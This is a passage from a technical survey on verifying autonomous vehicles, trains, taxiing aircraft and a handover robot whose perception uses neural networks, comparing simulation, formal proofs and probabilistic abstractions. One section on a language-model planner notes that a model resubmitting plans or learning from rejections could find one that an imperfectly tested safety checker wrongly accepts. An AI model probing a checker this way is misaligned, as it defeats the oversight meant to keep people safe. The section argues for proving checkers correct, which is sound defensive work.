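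Peper and colleagues also check whether the table still fits when the surroundings change. They collect runs in the new surroundings and use Bayes' rule to infer from the new counts which output probabilities are plausible for each bin. A bin's score is the probability that its output probabilities lie within the old intervals, and the overall score is the median over all bins. The four test sets from unchanged surroundings scored between 0.65 and 0.78. Ten sets with a large constant error added to the estimates all scored 0.0000.

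The added error was large enough to cut the success rate to 50.5% or less. The researchers left out surroundings with smaller errors because they could not clearly label them as old or new, so the experiment does not show whether the check detects moderate changes. The median can also hide a problem, since almost half of the bins could score zero without affecting it. Using the lowest score would be more cautious, but bins with little data made it unreliable.

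The second experiment used MountainCar with noisy images and a real perception network. The guaranteed success rate of 99.91% applies to states where the car is already climbing near top speed, a few steps from the goal. Peper and colleagues say the main limitation is the size of the models.

This check requires data from the new surroundings. If no image in the collection shows snow, neither a contract nor a table gives any evidence about snow. The problem is also difficult to detect on the road. Mitra and colleagues explain that a program monitoring a perception contract during operation would need the true state, but the car has only the estimate.

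### What to redo when a component changes

Developers often retrain networks, so it matters how much of the evidence still holds afterwards. The table compares a perception contract, a probabilistic abstraction and the error limits that Geng, Waite and colleagues derive from whole runs.

| Change | Perception contract | Probabilistic abstraction | Limits from whole runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New network | Test conformance again; keep the safety proof if the network passes | Run the network on the stored images, count again and recompute every probability | Record new runs, then recompute the limits and reachable sets |
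| New controller or brakes | Prove correctness again; keep the conformance tests if they cover the states the car now reaches | Keep the table and recompute the Markov chain | Record new runs, then recompute the limits and reachable sets |
| New camera | Take new images, then proceed as for a new network | Take new images, then proceed as for a new network | Record new runs, then recompute the limits and reachable sets |

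The contract saves the most work when the network changes, because the safety proof refers only to *M*. If the new network fails the conformance test, the developer can either retrain it, or can fit a new contract and repeat the proof. A better network may be safe in more lighting conditions, but the developer has to fit a new contract to find out.

A conformance rate such as 92.4% depends on how often each state occurs, and a new controller can change those frequencies. Limits derived from whole runs are even more sensitive, because any change to the loop can lead the car into different states.

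Recomputing a probabilistic abstraction is quick. Watson and colleagues needed about 80 seconds on a laptop to summarise the aircraft scenarios and six minutes for the racing car. Collecting images with known true states usually takes more work, so developers will want to reuse them. But if each unsuitable network has a 0.1% chance of passing the test by luck, and a developer tries 20 of them on the same images, the chance that at least one passes can reach 2%. Testing the final candidate on fresh images avoids this increase.

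### A planner that may propose anything

Some planners are large language models, which write a plan as text or a list of commands. No one can predict every plan such a model might produce, but another program can check each plan before the car carries it out, whereas the car cannot check whether an estimate is true. The formal model can then allow the planner to output anything, and the safety proof only has to cover the checker and the components that carry out the plan.

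Suppose that every plan for the braking car has the form "keep the present speed *v* for *T* seconds, then brake until the car stops". Carrying it out takes *vT* + *v*²/10 metres. The estimate may be 2 m too high, so the checker accepts a plan only if

*ŝ* > *vT* + *v*²/10 + 2

At 10 m/s and an estimated distance of 20 m, the checker accepts *T* = 0.5 s, which requires more than 17 m, and rejects *T* = 1 s, which requires more than 22 m. While the car carries out one plan, the language model proposes the next. The new plan replaces the old one if it passes the check. If it fails or arrives late, the car finishes the old plan and stops. The car is therefore always following a plan that ends before the obstacle, whichever language model wrote it. The checker has to add any distance the car travels between the picture and the start of the plan. Plans in which the car accelerates need a longer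 formula, like Fulton and Platzer's, described earlier.

This argument depends on the car carrying out exactly the commands that the checker accepted. If the language model writes its plan in English and another program translates it, the checker has to examine the translation. Perception also still needs a contract, because if the network fails to detect the obstacle, the checker can accept a plan that leads into it.

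The checker has to be proved correct, because testing is weak protection against a planner that can submit another plan after a rejection. Suppose a tested checker wrongly accepts one in every 1,000 unsafe plans. If the language model submits 20 different unsafe plans, the chance that at least one gets through is about 2%. A model that learns from its rejections could find a plan that the checker wrongly accepts sooner.

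Even a perfect checker enforces only the property in its formula. The checker above would let the car stop on a railway crossing. It also does not ensure that the car gets anywhere, because the car stands still if all of the language model's plans fail the check. A developer who installs a new language model can keep the safety proof, but has to measure again how often the model's plans pass and whether they are useful.

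## Methods that join simulation and formal models

Several methods combine simulations, which can include the real perception network, with formal models, which cover every behaviour.

| Method | What is proved | What is sampled | What passes between the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model checker writes scenarios for a simulator | Each scenario is possible in the model | Weather, starting positions, the driving software's reactions | Scripts one way, recorded runs the other |
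| A real network triggers events in a formal model | The control software is safe if perception is perfect | Images and changes in the surroundings | The model's state selects an image, and the network's detection selects an event |
| A co-simulation follows every branch | Nothing, but every permitted sequence of choices is run | Nothing, but there is only one starting state | A list of possible next states |
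| Simulations of black-box units yield reachable sets | All but a small share of starting states lead into the set, with stated confidence | Starting states | Trajectories, sometimes derivatives |

### A model checker writes the scenarios

Falsification usually searches within a scenario that an engineer has written, such as a pedestrian crossing the road. The VIVAS framework also generates the scenarios. *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, by Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, applies it to driving, starting from a small model of a three-lane motorway written for the model checker nuXmv. The car under test stays in the middle lane, aims for 5 m/s and brakes when another car is too close ahead. Two other cars are free to accelerate, brake and change lanes, within physical limits and without hitting another car.

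The researchers divided the road around the tested car into a three-by-three grid. A scenario states which cells two other cars occupy at one moment and which they occupy later. In one scenario, the first car is ahead on the left and the second is alongside on the right, and later both are ahead in the tested car's lane. To obtain a script for a scenario, the researchers gave the model checker nuXmv the claim that the scenario can never happen. The counterexample it returned was the script, a second-by-second plan for both cars. The researchers chose 144 of the 4,096 possible scenarios. nuXmv produced scripts for 142 of them within 1,000 s each and for the other two within 1,300 s.

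CARLA then ran each script in four kinds of weather and from three starting positions, with the other two cars 4 m behind the tested car, level with it or 4 m ahead. This made 1,728 runs for each of four AI driving agents from CARLA's public competition. A monitor checked whether the agent hit a car in front and whether the other cars really took up the planned positions. Each run therefore has one of four outcomes, whose counts follow from the paper's totals:

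| Agent | As planned, no collision | As planned, collision | Not as planned, no collision | Not as planned, collision | Scenarios that occurred at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interfuser | 735 | 81 | 740 | 172 | 90 of 144 |
| TCP | 234 | 1 | 1,475 | 18 | 64 of 144 |
| TF++ WP Ensemble | 525 | 85 | 975 | 143 | 86 of 144 |
| LAV | 213 | 18 | 1,293 | 204 | 35 of 144 |

All 144 scenarios are possible in the model, but in CARLA only 24% to 63% of them occurred, depending on the agent. Goyal and colleagues trace the gap to differences between the model and the simulator. The agents' speeds fluctuate by up to 1 m/s, and the scripts set how far the other cars drive regardless of where the tested car is. The model also limits acceleration to 5.6 m/s² and braking to 4.6 m/s², but some cars in CARLA reached 12 and 15 m/s². A run that did not go as planned is still useful as a sign that the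 model or the translation needs work.

The collision counts also need careful interpretation. TCP had only 19 collisions, but it stopped whenever another car approached in the next lane and failed to reach its destination in more than half of its runs. For TF++ WP Ensemble, 195 of the 228 collisions happened when the other cars started 4 m behind, because they then cut in at closer range. All three cars start level in the formal model, so most of these collisions came from a variation the researchers added afterwards. Some may also have been unavoidable, because the model keeps cars in the same lane more than 7 m apart but nothing enforces this gap in CARLA.

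One collision the researchers examined does look like the agent's fault. At night in heavy rain, a car moved into Interfuser's lane from the right. Interfuser kept accelerating even though the other car was already in its lane, and braked only after the impact. The same scenario caused no collision in the other three kinds of weather.

The model of the tested car does not have to be accurate or over-approximate the real car, because the monitor checks the recorded run using only the safety property and the model of the surroundings. A poor model of the tested car makes the scenarios less useful but does not cause wrong verdicts. This is a large practical advantage over an integrated formal model, where the proof is invalid if the network behaves differently from its description. But the method proves nothing about the agents, and the only evidence about each one comes from its 1,728 runs.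 At 5 to 10 minutes each, those runs take 6 to 12 days on one machine.

### A real network drives a formal model

The exchange can also go the other way, with a real network supplying the events in a formal model. Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024), in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, did this for an autonomous train in a shunting yard, as part of a German research project called KI-LOK. They had already modelled the train in B, a formal language that the railway industry has used for over 25 years, and verified its steering software on the assumption that perception is perfect. The model represents perception by events such as "detects the correct signal" and "wrongly detects a stop signal". In their earlier simulations, the researchers had set the probabilities of these events by hand. In the new study, each step works as follows:

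1. A program picks a random video image that matches the train's position and the state of the signals in the model.
2. YOLO, a widely used object-detection network, examines the image.
3. If YOLO reports a signal, the program triggers the corresponding event in the model.
4. With a probability of 75%, the train moves forward and its controller updates. Otherwise the surroundings change, for instance because a signal switches.

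The researchers tested two protections against YOLO's errors. A safety shield uses a map of the yard to ignore signals detected where the map shows none, and it stops the train if YOLO detects nothing where the map shows one. A certificate checker examines the part of the image in which YOLO found a signal and rejects the detection unless conventional image processing confirms features such as the signal's outline. In some tests, the checker did not check stop signals, so that it could not reject a real one. The researchers ran each setting 500 times.

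| Protection | Safe runs | Distance travelled (model units) | False detections | Correct detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.4 | 500 | None |
| Checker, except for stop signals | 100% | 6.1 | 500 | None |
| Checker | 63.2% | 221.2 | 0 | 2,335 |
| Shield | 82.8% | 247.8 | 20,611 | 9,155 |
| Shield and checker, except for stop signals | 80.4% | 247.0 | 20,993 | 8,929 |
| Shield and checker | 63.0% | 216.8 | 0 | 2,094 |

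Without protection, every run was safe because the train hardly moved. YOLO detected a stop signal that did not exist, and the train stopped before it came near a real one.

Adding the checker to the shield lowered the share of safe runs from 82.8% to 63.0%, even though the checker removed every false detection. It also rejected many correct detections, and Gruteser and colleagues replayed the runs to find out why this was dangerous. The shield stops the train only if no signal has been detected at a known position. In some runs, YOLO first correctly detected a signal that allowed the train to proceed, so the shield did not stop the train. The signal then changed to stop, the checker rejected YOLO's correct detection of the change, and the train drove past. The checker was particularly poor at confirming stop signals. Tests on separate images could have shown that it rejects too many of them,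 but not that the shield fails to catch the resulting errors.

Exempting stop signals from the checker brought the share of safe runs back to 80.4%. The remaining difference from the shield alone could be due to chance, given samples of 500. Even with the shield alone, about one run in six became dangerous. The researchers attribute this to an imperfect network, particularly the signals it missed.

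These percentages are not estimates of a real train's risk, because the researchers chose how often the surroundings change and the distance at which signals become visible. The program also picks a new image at every step, so an error caused by a dirty lens or low sun does not persist as the train approaches a signal. The researchers say they have not yet simulated real train rides. They tried a commercial train simulator but found it difficult to synchronize with a model that moves between discrete states.

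The proof from the earlier work does not cover these runs because it assumes perfect perception. The formal model still provides a precise definition of a dangerous situation, a record of each run that engineers can replay, and the shield.

### Running every permitted choice

Many formal models leave a choice open without assigning probabilities to the options. *Coupling Petri nets with Deterministic Formalisms Using Co-simulation* (Lawrence, Gomes and colleagues, 2016) presents a co-simulation method that runs every option instead of picking one at random.

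One example is a driverless train that passes a signal every 500 m. It aims for 27 m/s after a green signal, 15 m/s after yellow and 0 after red. The train model includes a standing passenger, who falls if the train's acceleration shifts them by more than 0.6 m. A Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places, models the signals with one place for each colour. Any colour can follow green, but two consecutive signals cannot both be yellow or both be red.

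Whenever the train reaches a signal, the Petri-net unit returns every possible next state. The orchestration algorithm continues the current run with one of them and starts a new run for each of the others, using a copy of the train's state. The train unit must therefore be able to save and restore its state.

This covers every sequence of signals, including those that random sampling would rarely produce, but the number of runs multiplies with each signal. Three choices at each of ten signals would give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 runs. In the train example, covering the first 80 s took ten runs, while covering 250 s took 2,322 runs and almost five minutes of computing.

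Engineers can reduce the number of runs by specifying which sequences to skip, such as those with two red signals in a row, or by fixing how every run begins. With such constraints, Lawrence and colleagues needed 285 runs and 43 s. The skipped sequences remain unchecked, so the result depends on the engineer's judgement that they are impossible or harmless. The researchers also suggest ending a run when it reaches a state from which another run has already started, but rounding and step errors make it hard to tell whether two states are the same.

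Branching also requires a finite list of choices, but the braking car's camera error can be any value within 2 m, and its starting distance can be any value within a range. Suppose that *B* = 14.9 m, commands take 0.2 s to reach the brakes and the car takes a picture 20.5 m from the obstacle. The car then stops at least 0.5 m short, whatever the camera errors are. If it takes that picture at 20.95 m instead, it can crash. Checking every branch from one starting point therefore does not prove that the car is safe when it starts 45 cm away from that point.

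### Verification tools as simulation units

Some simulation units come from tools that can also analyse sets of behaviours. *Co-Simulation of Hybrid Systems with SpaceEx and Uppaal* (Bogomolov, Greitschus and colleagues, 2015) uses FMI to connect two such tools, SpaceEx and UPPAAL. SpaceEx computes reachable sets for hybrid automata. However, an FMU made from either tool's model exchanges single values at single times, so the coupled system produces only individual trajectories.

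An FMU must also have exactly one next state. A hybrid automaton can allow a mode change at any time during an interval, but the exported SpaceEx unit always makes the change as soon as it can. Suppose the braking car's brakes may take hold at any time up to 0.2 s after the planner's command. A proof has to cover the whole interval, and for *B* = 14 m it would fail. The exported unit would always brake at once, so no simulation would show a collision.

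Co-simulation also loses some possible orderings of simultaneous events. Bogomolov and colleagues describe a chain of four state machines that can all act at the same moment. The second machine may either receive a message from the first or send one to the third, and UPPAAL's own analysis covers both cases. Under FMI, the orchestration algorithm handles the first machine's message first. The second machine is then busy receiving, so the third is free to send a message to the fourth. The simulation shows only this sequence, although others are possible.

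The researchers checked the coupling by simulating a heated room in SpaceEx and its thermostat in UPPAAL, then comparing the result with a single SpaceEx model of both. When the tools exchanged data every 1 time unit, the temperature clearly overshot the thermostat's switching limits because the thermostat detected each crossing only at the next exchange. The overshoot was smaller at an interval of 0.1, and at 0.01 the two results nearly matched.

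The coupled tools can still support statistical conclusions. The researchers compared a thermostat that switches within 1 time unit at 18 °C and 22 °C with one that switches within 2 time units at 19 °C and 21 °C. Over 100 runs of 100 time units each, the room spent an average of 40.3 time units outside the range of 18 to 22 °C with the faster thermostat and 48.8 with the slower one. These results are useful for choosing a thermostat, but a statistical model checker could have obtained them from any simulator.

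### Reachable sets from black-box units

Set propagation normally requires the system's equations, which a supplier's FMU may hide. Simulations can replace the equations if engineers can bound how fast neighbouring runs move apart. Suppose any two runs that start at most *r* apart are at most *L*(*t*) × *r* apart at time *t*. If engineers simulate one run from the centre of a set of starting states with radius *r*, then every run from that set is within *L*(*t*) × *r* of the simulated run at time *t*.

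Take the braking car with its brakes already on. Its distance from the obstacle after *t* seconds is

*d*(*t*) = *d*₀ − *v*₀*t* + 2.5*t*²

If two runs differ by at most *r* in both starting distance (in metres) and starting speed (in m/s), their distances at time *t* differ by at most (1 + *t*)*r*. A car that starts 12 m away at 10 m/s is 4.5 m away after one second. So all cars that start between 11.9 and 12.1 m away, at speeds between 9.9 and 10.1 m/s, are between 4.3 and 4.7 m away then. If the starting set is large, engineers divide it into boxes and simulate a run from the centre of each, because smaller boxes give tighter bounds.

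For a black-box unit, nobody can read *L*(*t*) off a formula. Bogomolov, Gomes and colleagues (2024), in *Reachability analysis of FMI models using data-driven dynamic sensitivity*, present two techniques for obtaining it. One simulates *N* random starting states from each box and finds the smallest *L*(*t*) that fits all these runs. For a box with *q* variables, the required number is

*N* ≥ (1/*ε*) × e/(e − 1) × (ln(1/*β*) + *q*)

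where e ≈ 2.718. With confidence 1 − *β*, the computed set then contains the runs from all starting states except a share of at most *ε*. For two variables, *ε* = 1% and *β* = 0.1%, this takes about 1,410 runs. With 100 runs, the number in one of the paper's tests, the excluded share could be as high as 8% at 95% confidence.

A stronger version covers every starting state, again with confidence 1 − *β*. It adds a safety margin for the gaps between samples, since starting states that are close together cannot lead to very different runs. But calculating the margin requires an upper bound on how fast runs can diverge, and for a black box that bound is unknown too.

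Bogomolov and colleagues propose estimating the bound. They take many batches of sampled pairs, record the fastest divergence in each batch, and fit a distribution with a finite maximum to these values. The estimate approaches the true bound as the number of samples grows. But with a finite number of samples, there is no guarantee of how close it is, so a margin based on it no longer guarantees that the set covers every start. In their experiments, they set the margin to zero and relied on the weaker guarantee.

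The other technique computes the divergence from derivatives. It follows a matrix *S*(*t*) whose entries state how much each variable at time *t* changes when each starting value changes slightly. If *J* contains the derivatives of the system's rates of change with respect to its present state, then

d*S*/d*t* = *J* × *S*, with *S*(0) the identity matrix

For the car with its brakes on, the entries in the distance row are 1 and −*t*, and their absolute values add up to the 1 + *t* above. For a system of several FMUs, the orchestration algorithm has to combine derivatives across units. If a position affects a force in another unit, and that force affects an acceleration in the original unit, the algorithm multiplies the derivatives along this path and adds the results for all such paths. This requires that the units supply their derivatives, which is optional in FMI, and that the connections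 have no algebraic loops. The number of equations also grows from *n* to *n* + *n*².

The derivative technique is exact for linear systems, apart from numerical error. For nonlinear systems, it ignores higher-order effects, so the computed set can omit states that the system reaches. The sampling technique gave larger, and therefore more cautious, sets for these systems but took considerably longer.

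In tests on random linear systems with up to six variables, the derivative technique reproduced the true divergence almost perfectly. The sampling technique became more accurate with more samples, but improved little beyond 80. The researchers also compared both techniques with Flow\*, an established tool that needs the system's equations. On the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test problem, both techniques produced a reachable set for the whole five seconds from a fairly large set of starting states, while Flow\* could not. However, it is easier to produce a reachable set without a proof than with one, and this comparison does not show that the sets contain every state the system can reach.

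Only one test coupled FMUs. It simulated two masses joined by springs and dampers, with each mass in its own FMU. The researchers checked that the derivatives agreed with those from a conventional solver, and the error shrank as they reduced the communication step. None of the tests included a neural network or a camera.

Sudden decisions are a more basic problem in composite pipelines. Both techniques assume that runs which start close together stay fairly close together, and the complete braking car violates this. With *B* = 14.9 m, a 0.2 s delay and every estimate 2 m too high, a car that takes a picture at 12.90 m gets an estimate of 14.90 m, brakes and stops 0.90 m short of the obstacle. A car that takes its picture at 12.91 m does not brake until the next one, and hits the obstacle. Its stopping point is 0.99 m further on, although it started 1 cm further back. For starts 1 mm apart,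 the stopping points differ by 0.999 m. The ratio of the gap between stopping points to the gap between starts has no upper limit, so no value of *L* works. An estimate of *L* from samples would still be finite, and the engineer could not tell from the calculation that it is meaningless.

Hsieh describes a framework called DryVR that avoids much of this problem by treating only the motion within each mode as a black box. The switches between modes form a graph that the engineer knows. Hsieh's own work with drones and other vehicles follows the same idea, using simulation-based reachability to test whether each vehicle's motion matches the assumptions in the safety proof.

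For the braking car, the camera's error limit, the planner's rule and the delay can stay in the formal model. For *B* = 15 m, the designer can use the model to prove that the brakes always engage more than 10 m from the obstacle. The supplier's black-box brake unit only has to stop the car within 10 m from a speed of 10 m/s. Simulations can test this without a camera or a planner, and they involve no sudden decisions unless the brake unit makes its own. If they show that the car may need 10.2 m, the designer can raise *B* to 15.2 m without changing the rest of the proof.

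## Systems analysed by both approaches

Several research groups have analysed aircraft that use a camera to steer themselves along a runway or taxiway. Some groups used simulation and others used formal models. Boeing built the original system as an experiment for a project of DARPA, the US defence research agency. Its perception network, TaxiNet, uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's cross-track error (its distance from the centre line) and heading error (its angle to the centre line). A controller turns these estimates into a steering command.

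Every study concerns whether the aircraft stays within a set distance of the centre line, but the distance is 1.5 m in one study, 8 m in two and 10 m in another. The controllers also differ, and one study uses a much smaller network. The studies' percentages and proofs therefore can't be compared directly.

### Failures in a flight simulator

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, ran the complete system in the flight simulator X-Plane, using Scenic to describe the scenarios and VerifAI to run them. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centre line. Many runs started further out, so the researchers checked the weaker property that the aircraft came within 1.5 m during the first 10 s and stayed there for the rest of the 30 s run.

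Each run had a random starting point up to 8 m to either side of the line and up to 2,000 m along the runway. Heading, cloud, rain and time of day (6 am to 6 pm) also varied. The aircraft met the requirement in 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9.1%. The sampling error in the first figure is about 1.5 percentage points either way, but the figure applies only to this mixture of conditions, not to ordinary airport traffic.

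Fremont and colleagues then plotted the robustness scores against each quantity they had varied. The aircraft consistently failed in the early morning. It also veered off the runway between about 1,350 and 1,500 m, where another runway crosses and the markings disappear. More surprisingly, it often did badly on clear afternoons, when the images were bright. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the image shortly after noon and moves across it. They repeated the runs with shadows switched off in X-Plane, which would be impossible at a real airport, and the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

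They also replaced the network's estimates with the true values and reran the failing cases. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the fault lay in the network, not the controller. They retrained the network in three ways, each time with the same number of images as the original training.

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
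| New random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| New conditions, spread more evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra weight on the start of the runway and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version did better at the crossing but still typically strayed several metres there, and it did worse than the other two retrained versions on the rest of the runway. Adding failures to an existing training set could even lower the success rate. When the researchers trained the 82% version further with 20% more images, all from around the crossing, its success rate fell to 73%. The same number of extra images from general conditions raised it to 85%. Fremont and colleagues call the remaining 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system, though Boeing never intended to deploy this prototype.

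### A proof over generated images

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, proved that a similar aircraft stays on the runway. Their network is far smaller than TaxiNet and receives a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels, while TaxiNet receives a colour image of 360 by 200. It estimates the cross-track error *p* and the heading error *θ*, and the steering angle is

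*φ* = −0.74*p* − 0.44*θ*

with angles in degrees. An aircraft that is 3 m to the right and pointing straight ahead therefore steers 2.2° to the left. At its speed of 5 m/s, this turns it by about 2.2° per second.

The researchers replaced the camera with an image generator, a GAN that has two random inputs, and trained it on 10,000 X-Plane images from a 200 m stretch of runway. The random inputs represent differences along the runway, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. Most verifiers can't handle the layers of a typical image generator, so the researchers trained a simpler network to copy theirs and connected it to the control network.

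The analysis divided the aircraft's states into 16,384 cells, each spanning about 17 cm of sideways position and half a degree of heading. It used a verifier's bounds on the steering angle in each cell to compute every cell the aircraft might enter next. A cell counts as possibly unsafe if it lies beyond the runway's edge, 10 m from the centre line, or if the aircraft might eventually reach such a cell from it. An aircraft that starts in any other cell is safe for runs of any length.

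The aircraft is safe from any position on the runway if its heading error is reasonably small. In the cells without a proof, the aircraft is near the runway's edge and pointing outwards, so it probably has no time to turn. For starting positions on the runway with headings within 10° of straight ahead, the reachable set shrinks to a small region near the centre line within 16 s. It then stops changing, which proves that the aircraft stays there.

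Katz and colleagues also simulated the aircraft from nine starting positions, once from each with X-Plane's images and once with generated ones. The paths were similar, and every run ended near the centre line. Unlike the proof, the few runs with X-Plane's images test the controller on images that did not come from the generator.

The researchers measured how much the generator leaves out by computing the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce. Another version of the simplified generator seemed to produce only views between the dashes of the centre line, so a proof based on it would have ignored most of the line's markings. The chosen version came much closer to the training images but did not match them exactly.

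The training images also came from one stretch of runway, and the researchers leave other weather and times of day to future work. The proof therefore does not cover the moving shadows or the crossing that caused many of the failures in X-Plane. When a method fails to prove a system safe, the reason may only be that the method is too coarse. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the baseline method could not prove a taxiing aircraft safe at 3 s, but a method that analyses two control steps together could.

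### From counted errors to a probability

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, analysed TaxiNet by replacing it and the camera with a probabilistic abstraction. They ran the network on 11,108 images and counted its errors. Their bins and failure limits (8 m and 35°) were the same as in the later analysis by Watson and colleagues. The table shows how TaxiNet classified the heading.

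| True heading | Classified as left | Classified as straight | Classified as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The controller in this model has only three commands: go straight, turn left and turn right. If the aircraft starts on the centre line and points along it, multiplying out the published probabilities gives only a 61% chance that the first command is "go straight". After three commands, there is about a 0.9% chance that the aircraft has left the taxiway and about a 1.7% chance that it has turned too far.

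Almost all of this risk is on the right. After a mistaken left turn, TaxiNet nearly always classifies the aircraft's heading as left, and the controller corrects the turn. After a mistaken right turn, TaxiNet often classifies the heading as straight ahead. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may explain the difference. A developer can use these results to decide which images to add to the training set.

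The researchers also tested a guard that rejects an image when the values inside the network match a pattern linked to large errors. After a rejection, the system takes another picture, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. The guard rejected 17.9% of the images. Among the rest, TaxiNet chose the right heading bin for 76%, up from 70%, and the calculated failure probabilities fell.

In the model, these ten attempts are independent, so the chance of an abort at each step is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. The real system would probably abort far more often, because a shadow or a faded marking can spoil several pictures in a row.

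PRISM calculated one failure probability over 29 commands in less than 0.1 s. The tool for computing confidence intervals, which allow for the limited number of images, handled only three commands within a two-hour limit, and even then the researchers had to leave out errors that never occurred in their data. For example, none of the 2,101 images with a left heading led to the answer "right", but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as 0.14%. A single table also averages over lighting conditions, so Watson and colleagues later made separate tables for bright and dark images.

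### What the network may get wrong

A developer can also ask which errors are harmless. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, compute the weakest assumption on perception, a condition that a network satisfies exactly when the aircraft stays within its limits of 8 m and 35°. The calculation has four steps:

1. Combine the models of the controller and the aircraft, and let perception return any estimate at any time.
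2. Mark every state from which the aircraft will break a limit before perception can return another estimate.
3. Forbid every estimate that leads to a marked state.
4. Build a state machine that accepts all sequences of estimates without a forbidden one.

The researchers turn the result into separate conditions for individual true states. If the aircraft is more than 2.7 m to the right of the centre line and points more than 11.66° to the right, any command except "turn left" breaks a limit. Three of the nine possible estimates lead to a left turn. TaxiNet may wrongly estimate that the aircraft is in the centre or that it points straight ahead, but not both.

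This condition is much weaker than full accuracy. If position and heading errors are independent and occur at the rates in the paper's probabilistic model, TaxiNet estimates both position and heading correctly in about 31% of such cases and meets the weaker condition in about 74%. It therefore fails the weaker condition about one time in four, in a state where a single wrong command is enough to break a limit.

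Like perception contracts, these conditions refer to the true state, so Păsăreanu and colleagues compute a second assumption that refers only to the estimates. They use it as a monitor that stops the system when an estimate violates the assumption. With three bins for position, the combined model of controller and aircraft has 99 states and the monitor has 7. With 101 bins, the model has 92,709 states and the monitor has 301, and the calculation takes 82 s.

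The monitor does not need the true state because the model's motion is completely predictable. The aircraft starts at a known point, the estimates determine the commands, and each command moves the aircraft by a fixed amount. The monitor therefore in effect calculates the aircraft's position from the commands alone. Its 7 states correspond to the 7 combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can reach safely.

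The modelled aircraft moves so predictably that it does not need a camera, whereas a real one would drift in the wind. A broken network that always outputs "on the centre line, pointing straight" satisfies the assumption, because the modelled aircraft then goes straight forever. The method also works for models with uncertain motion, but the monitor would then have to reject more estimates.

The monitor already rejects a lot. PRISM confirmed that the monitored aircraft never breaks a limit in the model, but the probability that the monitor stops it approaches 1 as the run gets longer. A more accurate version of the network only delays the stop. A stopped aircraft also counts as safe in the proof, wherever it has stopped.

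### Reading the four results together

The table sets the studies side by side. The two by Păsăreanu's group appear under their methods.

| | Fremont and colleagues | Katz and colleagues | Păsăreanu and colleagues, counted errors | Păsăreanu and colleagues, weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How often, and why, does the aircraft fail to reach and keep within 1.5 m? | From which states can it never go beyond 10 m? | How probable is it that it exceeds 8 m or 35°? | Which estimates keep it within 8 m and 35°? |
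| Real network kept? | Yes | Yes, but a much smaller one than TaxiNet | No, a table of its errors replaces it | No, the result applies to any network |
| Images | X-Plane renders them during each run | A trained generator produces them | TaxiNet classifies 11,108 stored images beforehand | None |
| Main assumption | X-Plane resembles the real runway | The generator covers the real images | The stored images are representative and errors are independent | The aircraft moves exactly as modelled |
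| Computing cost | Over 33 hours of simulated taxiing; computing time not reported | 16,384 cells; computing time not reported | Under 0.1 s, but over two hours for most confidence intervals | 0.08 to 82 s |
| Verdict | 55.2% of runs succeed, 86% after retraining | Safe unless the aircraft starts near the edge pointing outwards | About 0.9% (distance) and 1.7% (heading) after three commands | Safe if the monitor may stop the aircraft |

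The 9.1% of X-Plane runs that left the runway are consistent with the proof by Katz and colleagues, because those runs used a different network, more varied weather and a longer stretch of runway. The 0.9% risk after three commands cannot be compared with the 9.1% after 30 s, because a command has no defined duration in the formal model.

Both approaches have been used to test whether the rest of the system is safe when perception is perfect. Fremont and colleagues reran their failing simulations with true values in place of the perception outputs. In the study on assumptions, Păsăreanu and colleagues connected their model to a perfect perception component, and a model checker found no violation. The simulations used a realistic aircraft model but repeated only the runs that had failed, while the model checker covered every run of a much cruder aircraft model from a single starting state.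 The controllers were different, so neither result directly confirms the other, but both suggest that perception is the weak part.

Only the simulations revealed what caused the errors, because neither a table of counted errors nor a model that lets perception return any output represents shadows. The formal analyses show which errors matter. For instance, a tester could use the condition for an aircraft on the right to choose which of the many misclassified images to investigate first.

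### One robot task, three kinds of evidence

Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) planned *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* as a comparison. A humanoid robot called BERT 2 picks up a table leg and holds it out to a person. The robot should let go once its sensors show that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. The researchers required at least 95% of handovers to succeed in a factory and at least 60% in a research laboratory.

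The robot handover task was analysed with the model checker PRISM, with a simulator that ran the robot's real control code, and in experiments with the robot itself. In the experiments, ten volunteers each completed ten handovers after some practice.

| | Model checking | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful handovers | Over 99.999% | 80 of 100 | 88 of 100 |
| Robot drops the leg | Not in the model | 20% | 3 of 100 in a separate test |
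| Sensors miss the person's pull or hand | Possible, but the robot keeps trying | Did not occur | 10 of 100 |

The formal model was too optimistic, partly because nobody had thought of the robot dropping the leg until the researchers watched the first simulations. The model also gave each sensor a 5% chance of missing the person at every reading and let the robot try again for up to 100 s, so a few failed readings hardly mattered. On the real robot, all seven failures to detect a pull happened when people pulled more gently than usual, and repeated readings help little if the person keeps pulling gently.

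The simulator overestimated how often the robot would drop things and underestimated how often its sensors would fail. These errors partly cancelled out, so the simulated success rate of 80% was close to the robot's 88%. With 100 trials each, chance alone could explain the difference between the success rates, but the difference between the simulator's 20 drops and the robot's 3 is much too large to be due to chance.

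The choice of requirement also affected how serious the disagreement looked. The robot met the 60% laboratory target under all three methods, so comparing verdicts on that target alone would have shown no disagreement. For the 95% target, model checking gave a clear pass, but the 88 successes give a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 94%, which lies entirely below the target.

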